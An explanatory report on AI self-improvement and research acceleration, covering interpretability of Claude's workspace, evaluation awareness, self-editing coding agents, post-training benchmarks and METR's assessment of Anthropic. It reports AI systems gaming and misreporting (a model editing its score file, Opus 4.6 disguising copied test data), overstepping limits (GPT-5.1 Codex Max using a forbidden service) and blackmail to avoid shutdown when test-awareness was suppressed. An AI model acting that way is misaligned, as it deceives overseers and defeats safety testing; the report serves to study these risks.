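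Claude's answers depend on these patterns. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared on the list before it answered. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, they asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared on the list, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight.

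On average, these patterns make up only 6–7% of the activity that represents a concept, but they have most of the influence on what Claude reports. When the researchers swapped this part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. When they suppressed the whole workspace, Claude still wrote fluently but could hardly solve multi-step problems.

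Gurnee and colleagues claim only that Claude has some of the functions of what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. They take no position on subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the experiments do not show that Claude can feel anything, and that it is unclear whether any experiment could. The company also reports that suppressing the workspace made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. But suppression had the same effect when Claude described another person's experience in an imagined scene, so Claude's vivid language about experience does not depend on Claude having any experience itself.

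The comparison with the brain also has limits. The brain keeps information in its workspace by sending signals repeatedly round the same circuits, whereas Claude's workspace develops during a single pass through the network. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe questioning Anthropic's researchers while the paper was still in progress in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the work on an open model.

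The method could also help people oversee AI. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, but the model edited the file containing the score instead. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared among the words in its workspace.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness can develop quickly. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

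A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. Anthropic examined whether recognition changed Claude's behaviour, using a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Some earlier models had threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its workspace before it wrote anything, so a check of its written reasoning might have missed its suspicion that the scenario was staged.

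The researchers then switched off the patterns linked to such words and reran the scenario, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail. In its summary, Anthropic does not say how often this happened and concludes only that the earlier good behaviour "may have been driven in part" by recognition of the test. That conclusion assumes that the edit removed the model's suspicion without changing anything else that affects its behaviour.

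Claude may have recognised the scenario only because it resembled stories in its training data. The result would then be poor evidence of a sense of self, but the problem for safety testing would be just as serious. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. In 1,000 tests, its developers should see about 50 incidents if it recognises none of the tests and about 40 if it recognises a fifth of them. If it recognises 99%, there is about a 60% chance that they will see no incidents, even though the model is just as dangerous.

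The average recognition rate may also make tests look more reliable than they are. Developers can't wait for a real opportunity for blackmail or sabotage, so they have to invent one. The most dramatic scenarios are probably the easiest for a model to recognise as tests, so tests for the worst behaviour might be the least informative.

Developers can make tests more realistic or, as Anthropic did, edit a model's activations to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that editing would be less useful if models could detect it. Unprompted detection seems rare for now, since Lindsey found signs of it in only 2 of 50 trials. But small changes to Gemma produced large gains in detection, so it could quickly become more common. Developers would therefore need to check whether each new model detects the edit.

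## Experiments with self-improving programs and AI researchers

Some programs already improve themselves without the introspection that those experiments looked for. They make a change, run a test and keep what works.

### A program that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented self-improving programs. The program tests each change instead of requiring a proof, as the theoretical Gödel machine would, and it keeps many variants, as in evolution.

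The program is a coding agent, which means a language model plus ordinary Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. It can rewrite the Python code but not the model. It started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and a crude editor that could only replace whole files. Each round then had five steps:

1. Selection. A fixed formula picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
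2. Diagnosis. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. Modification. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes a new agent.
4. Testing. The new agent tries to fix 10 faults from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. If it passes this basic check it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to 200.
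5. Storage. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. About half of the new agents qualified.

The selection formula gives each agent a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of problems it solves and *n* is the number of working offspring it has. An agent that solves half the problems and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05, so the formula picks it a tenth as often. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely to become parents. This stops the program from spending its whole budget on the current leader.

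After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, up from 20.0% at the start. The program had given itself an editor that could replace a single passage, a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best, and a record of what it had already tried. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

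Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two reduced versions to find out how much the recursion mattered. In one, the original agent made every modification, so better agents never used their skills on the next change. This version still reached 39.0%, so 19 of the full version's 30 percentage points of improvement came from trial and error without recursion, and recursion added about 11. The other version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, and it reached only 23.0%. The 11-point estimate is rough, because the full version cost about twice as much to run as either reduced version and the repeat runs that the paper reports were on a cheaper benchmark called Polyglot.

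Test information may also have leaked into the agents, because the diagnosing model had access to SWE-bench's hidden tests for the failed problems. The researchers checked the agents' changes and found no memorised answers. The best agent also beat the original on Polyglot, which was new to it (28.9% against 14.2%), and with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59.5% against 19.0%). The improvement therefore seems mostly genuine.

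But the program could not change the model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because it needs so much computing power, and they don't know whether a longer run would have kept producing improvements. Later designs vary the idea. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

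### AlphaEvolve and faster training

Google's AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it runs on. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer must still supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores code. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator ranks them, and the best ones go back into the pool for the next round.

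Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to break up large matrix multiplications, an operation that language models perform constantly. This made that part of Gemini's code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The code therefore took up only about 5% of the training time, and by Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that in this self-improvement loop. Google Cloud adds that AlphaEvolve's improved task scheduling recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

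The labour saved was probably more important than the 1% cut in training time, which does little to speed up the arrival of the next model. Google DeepMind says that optimising this kind of code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Engineers can use the time saved to work on something else.

People also have to build and maintain the evaluator. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design small detectors that read a model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible performance. To get this result, the researchers had to build the test environment, try a small run, work out why results on fresh data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, and run it again.

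### Loops without outside feedback

Both programs are scored on whether the code runs, not on the language model's own judgment. Self-improvement loops without such an outside check tend to level off or get worse.

Self-correction is the simplest case. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which nine language models revised drafts in seven language pairs. The revisions made the text more fluent but improved its accuracy much less, and they moved it towards the model's own style instead of correcting the draft's errors. This isn't surprising, since the model has to find its mistakes with the same knowledge that produced them. Models do better with explicit requirements they can check, such as a word limit. Almost all the recent systems in the survey rely on some outside signal, and papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

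Model collapse, the decline of models trained on earlier models' output, is a more lasting version of the problem. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original data mentions a certain fact. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If so, neither the successor nor any later model learns it, because each is trained only on the previous model's output. Rare material disappears first, and the output becomes more uniform. Keeping the original data in each model's training data prevents this particular loss, because every generation gets another chance to learn the fact.

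The computer scientist Hector Zenil turned this into a general theoretical claim in 2026. He treats self-training as a series of generations and assumes that the share of outside data falls towards zero. He argues that, under this assumption, a model's output loses variety and its picture of the world drifts, whatever the network's design.

The assumption limits how far the result applies to RSI. When an agent runs code, the outcome is new information that the model did not write. Zenil's claim is a good reason to doubt that a model could become superintelligent by studying its own writing, but it applies much less to an AI company, where every training run is also an experiment. The quality of the outside test is then crucial, because a flawed test can reward changes that are not improvements.

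### Research tasks with a score

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code around a model. To build a better model, an agent would also have to do research on training. Several tests measure how well agents do parts of that work.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model that had only been pre-trained. Each agent had ten hours on one high-end chip to raise the model's score on a particular test, such as school mathematics or medical questions. The agent had to find its own data and choose its own training method. The researchers repeated this for four models and seven tests.

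| Version of the small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | 7.5% |
| Before post-training, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| After post-training by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The developers' official versions | 51.1% |

The agent tripled the original score, but putting a few examples in the prompt achieved about two-thirds of that gain without any training. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach about 30% simply by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers, but that going from there to 51% will be much harder.

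AI agents sometimes beat professional developers at training a model for a single skill. One agent trained Google's small Gemma model to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google built its version for general use, while the agent could train for that one test alone.

Opus 4.6, the best agent, was also caught cheating most often. An AI judge checked the runs and raised 23 flags for using test material in training, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. It raised none against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the second-highest score. Opus 4.6 once copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training,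 it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see. A self-improving program that selected agents by score alone would favour agents that cheated in these ways whenever the judge missed it.

These results date from March 2026 and are already old. The leading score had risen from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have since improved on it by organising the agent's work better. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had compared such systems with newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the newer systems have built-in human expertise. RSI-Dojo instead generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training itself. This learning would change the model's weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept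 fixed.

Anthropic uses a simpler test, in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In about a year, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. A 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement. Gemini's code left far less, which is why a real discovery by AlphaEvolve saved only 1%. The test is good evidence that Claude has quickly become better at this work, but Claude could not make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times faster. Anthropic also cites a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce published research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

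*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other successes of this kind. Agents have beaten a human baseline at speeding up the training of NanoGPT. In the automated weak-to-strong researcher, an experiment from April 2026, a team of agents worked in parallel on the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison. Here too the agents had a number to improve, which was the stronger model's performance after training.

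### Research without a score

Most research doesn't come with such a number. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review. One of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading conference on language research, with some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues regard this as weak evidence. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those that were accepted.

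Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call shadow evaluations. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, and gave an agent the main question from each paper. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and further credit for experiments. Members of both teams then graded the results.

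They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers found the data and experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing almost impossible to understand.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them as soon as the results looked poor. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours.

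The agents had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the same faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again, although both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

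Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and it says so in the paper. A software fault repeatedly wiped part of the agents' working memory. To check whether the setup had caused the failure, the researchers repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. It failed in much the same way, though it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and companies have since released more capable ones. The result is best read as showing how mid-2026 agents performed on two hard questions.

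### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A score lets an agent make progress without good judgement. To train NanoGPT faster, it can try a thousand changes, most of them pointless, and keep the few that save time, without needing to know why they worked. An agent writing a paper has to decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and no program can determine which it is.

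Before an agent starts a scored task, people have also done the hardest part. They have chosen a problem worth solving, found a way to measure success and made the measurement difficult to cheat. In the shadow evaluations, people supplied only the question, and the agents had to do the rest.

The line between the two kinds of task could move. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a score to train models to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues see their reviewers' repeated rejections as a hint that this might work. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Repeating the experiment with a mix of good and bad papers would be a much better test.

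It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that companies may make a lot of progress through scored tasks alone, such as making training code more efficient. In that case, agents that can't write a decent conference paper could still speed up the self-improvement loop considerably.

### The claim that self-improvement has no empirical support

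Some critics think this evidence shows very little. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that sixty years after Good's paper there are "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. He says no system has shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Experiments have produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and human researchers supplied the goals, the tests and every major advance in design.

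His main claim still holds for the published record in late 2026. Each system described here improved one part of the process, while people supplied the rest. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) reported in July that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral thesis was on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to judge its own results well.

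The claim about one or two cycles was out of date when El Louadi made it. Six months earlier, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had reported that the Darwin Gödel Machine was still finding better agents after its 56th round.

El Louadi's two charts are also weaker evidence than they seem. He calculated the smooth line of AI progress in the first from the growth in computing power and a fixed formula for how performance depends on it, so the line could not have shown acceleration from self-improvement even if there had been any. The second shows yearly gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains were bound to shrink as models approached that limit.

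The lack of a full demonstration is fair evidence that RSI is hard and that nobody has achieved it by accident. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company made a serious attempt, because the published experiments either kept the large model frozen or used small ones. Including the training of a leading model in the loop costs far more than a university can spend. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know about self-improvement inside the leading companies only from what those companies choose to publish.

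## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, work at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examine evidence that AI companies usually keep private. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

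According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. The data included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, internal surveys and the company's spending on running agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

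### A faster rate since October 2025

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on this scale after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

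METR, which saw the company's figures, is confident that the faster rise was not caused by faster growth in training compute, which could have produced it without any help from AI. Training compute had been growing for years, and the earlier rate already reflects that growth, so compute could explain the change only if it had started growing much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these equal 12- to 15-fold yearly growth in compute. If scores keep rising with the logarithm of compute, as they have in the past, speeding up progress 1.9 times through compute alone would have required training compute to grow roughly 40- to 60-fold a year.

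Part of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's published estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise carried on at the old pace. As thezvi notes, one could argue this from the released models alone.

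The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 rather than 1.9, and it gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be misleading. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration.

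The index also favours tasks that are easy to mark. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that handled the engineering well still produced research that the reviewers rejected. The rate of improvement on easily marked tasks could therefore double while the ability to do open-ended research changes much less.

### How much of the change is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, this means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI. METR says there is substantial uncertainty in this estimate. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

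The ideal test would be to have some of Anthropic's researchers work without AI for several months. METR has tried similar experiments with software developers and found them difficult to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts. In the first, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. The second began in August 2025 with newer tools, and a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained the least from AI, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

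Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that ruling out training compute leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce ideas and code faster, they have more to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

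Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles too, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half.

This dispute is partly about what to count, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy those chips if AI had not made its researchers faster. But it matters for policy because, if Tadepalli is right, limiting the computing power companies use for research would slow the loop considerably, even if their AI systems kept improving.

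### The redacted evidence

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's original report was about 100 pages long. The missing parts include its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check its tentative conclusion that none is likely to stop progress within the next twelve months.

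Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risk METR was investigating.

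That is a good reason to keep technical methods secret. It is a less convincing reason to withhold the size of the acceleration, since a competitor learns little about how to go faster from a more precise estimate of Anthropic's speed. Yet *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, from KSL, reports that the redactions also limited how far METR could share more detailed estimates. thezvi thinks the access was worth the redactions but wants the US Congress to demand the full report.

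Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it mixed incentives. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also attract regulators if it showed that the progress was getting hard to control.

An outside review can inform the public even when the evidence stays hidden. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it said it might plausibly have passed that mark, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),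 METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The companies' own measures

AI companies publish several other figures on how much of their research AI does. These figures measure different things, and none directly measures the speed of research.

| Measure | What the company counts | Reported result |
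|---|---|---|
| AI-written code (Anthropic) | Claude's share of the code added to the company's shared codebase | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code per engineer (Anthropic) | How much code a typical engineer adds | About 8 times the 2021–2025 level |
| Work that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | Share of AI research and development in which Claude does most of a task from start to finish, under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
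| Coding agents' use of chips (OpenAI) | Share of research compute spent on running AI for coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| "Research intern" (OpenAI) | A system that does well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction | Reached in September 2026, according to OpenAI |

Code is the easiest of these to count and probably the least informative. If an engineer spends a third of the week writing code and AI takes over all of it, the engineer's output rises by at most half. AI also tends to make code longer or more plentiful without making it more useful. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

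The index of work that Claude leads is more relevant to self-improvement because it covers research as well as coding and records who does most of each task. But it does not measure how much faster research is progressing. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks because it has taken over the easiest quarter, or because it does many small jobs that nobody would have done before. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the tasks. OpenAI defined its "research intern" milestone and judged whether it had met it. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

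Two of Anthropic's tests measure ability more directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite another test, in which Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. This is some evidence that judgement is improving along with speed, though choosing between options in a test is easier than deciding what to investigate. All these figures are self-reported, and nobody outside has audited them.

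### How a 12-fold gain can become a twofold one

In October, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about 6 times for Mythos 5. Either these estimates or METR's twofold figure may seem badly wrong.

The polls are poor evidence. METR calls them very weak because employees answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to a fourfold gain that Anthropic reported in April, and asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes may count this as a huge saving over making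 it by hand, even if nobody would have bothered to do so.

But the two figures could both be roughly right. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times as fast at four-fifths of their work and no faster at the rest. By Amdahl's law, their output rises only 3.75-fold. If computing power for experiments does not increase as well, Greenblatt's model then gives:

3.75^0.55 ≈ 2.1

So even a truthful 12-fold gain on most tasks can become a twofold gain in progress.

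The two figures also have different baselines. Employees compared their work with working without any AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period in which its staff already had some help from AI. The employees were also judging the latest internal model, while the index covers models the company built over the past year, mostly with weaker tools. If the newest model is much more useful, part of its effect will appear only in the models it helps to build.

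### When the loop would sustain itself

A company can double its pace without setting off a loop that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask a narrower question: would progress continue to speed up if the company stopped adding people and computing power? They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

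(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The first quantity, the return to research, is the *r* of the earlier estimates. They put it at about 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity, about 6.5, comes from the past relationship between computing power and scores on Epoch's index. The outcome therefore depends on the second quantity, the productivity gain per index point, which has to exceed their threshold of 1/6.5, or about 15%.

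If algorithms become twice as efficient, the model gains about 4.5 points on the index. If each point raises research effort by roughly 15%, those 4.5 points double it, which eventually makes the algorithms twice as efficient again, and the loop keeps going. At 9% a point, their estimate of the gain so far, the same 4.5 points raise research effort by only about 47%. The next turn of the loop raises it by about 24%, and the effect fades.

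Cunningham and colleagues got the 9% by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If AI had no effect on productivity then and multiplies it by four now, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. They think the fourfold gain, which comes from an Anthropic staff survey, is very likely too high, so the true increase per point over that period may be even lower. They concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger.

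The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. The 15% threshold depends on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold for the whole process. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the return to research and push the threshold back up. They left out the recent surge in computing power for running coding agents because they did not know what share of spending it represents.

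Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of training more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". By Amdahl's law, almost eliminating half of the computation only halves the total. A process that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

Money could speed up progress, because better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening inside AI companies. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if better algorithms alone were not enough to sustain it, as long as investors and customers kept paying.

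### Evidence from everyday work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks benchmarks distort how capable AI appears. His criticism concerns the task horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's well-known chart of these horizons uses benchmark tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. Naam compares the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI.

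Naam finds that real work is messier and that AI manages much shorter tasks there. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had predicted by extending METR's chart or in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates its own development. Naam says the gap between these forecasts and real work is growing.

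This supports METR's own warning about easily marked tasks, and it is a strong objection to treating a benchmark trend as a forecast of full automation. It is a weaker objection to the claim that research has sped up, because Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, and an assistant that can handle only short tasks can still save a lot of time. Four months of data from one company may also be misleading. As models improve, people give them harder jobs, which could hold down the measured success rate. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his evidence and METR's mostly concern different companies.

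### What METR's figure changes

When Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation, the main evidence of faster research was what employees said about their own productivity. METR's assessment adds a measured change in the models, which makes it harder to dismiss the feedback as an illusion among enthusiastic staff. Since faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, it also suggests that Anthropic's algorithms, data and training methods are improving faster than the historical estimates used in the calculation.

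The doubling of Anthropic's progress does not show that the loop has passed the threshold, because the company was still adding inputs and the threshold concerns what would happen if it stopped. We also can't simply put METR's figure into the formula, because the estimate of the return to research assumes steady progress, and METR found that progress was no longer steady. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Cunningham and colleagues already thought a self-sustaining acceleration was most likely to come first.

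Comparing two average rates also doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. Anthropic may have moved to a new steady pace, twice as fast as the old one, because its staff all began using coding agents within about a year. Or each model may be speeding up the next by a growing amount. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it found no clear bottlenecks, though it says it may have missed some. More data from the same index would help distinguish these cases, particularly if Anthropic also published how fast its research compute was growing. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis. In either case, Anthropic now makes about as much progress during a three-month safety review as it used to make in six months.

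## How well human oversight has kept up

When AI doubles a company's output, people have twice as much to check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how one mid-sized business software company coped. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague can review before accepting.

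### Code review

The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
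|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The amount of code that no person reviewed rose much faster than its share of the total, because the total itself tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People reviewed more code than before, but they could not keep up with the growth.

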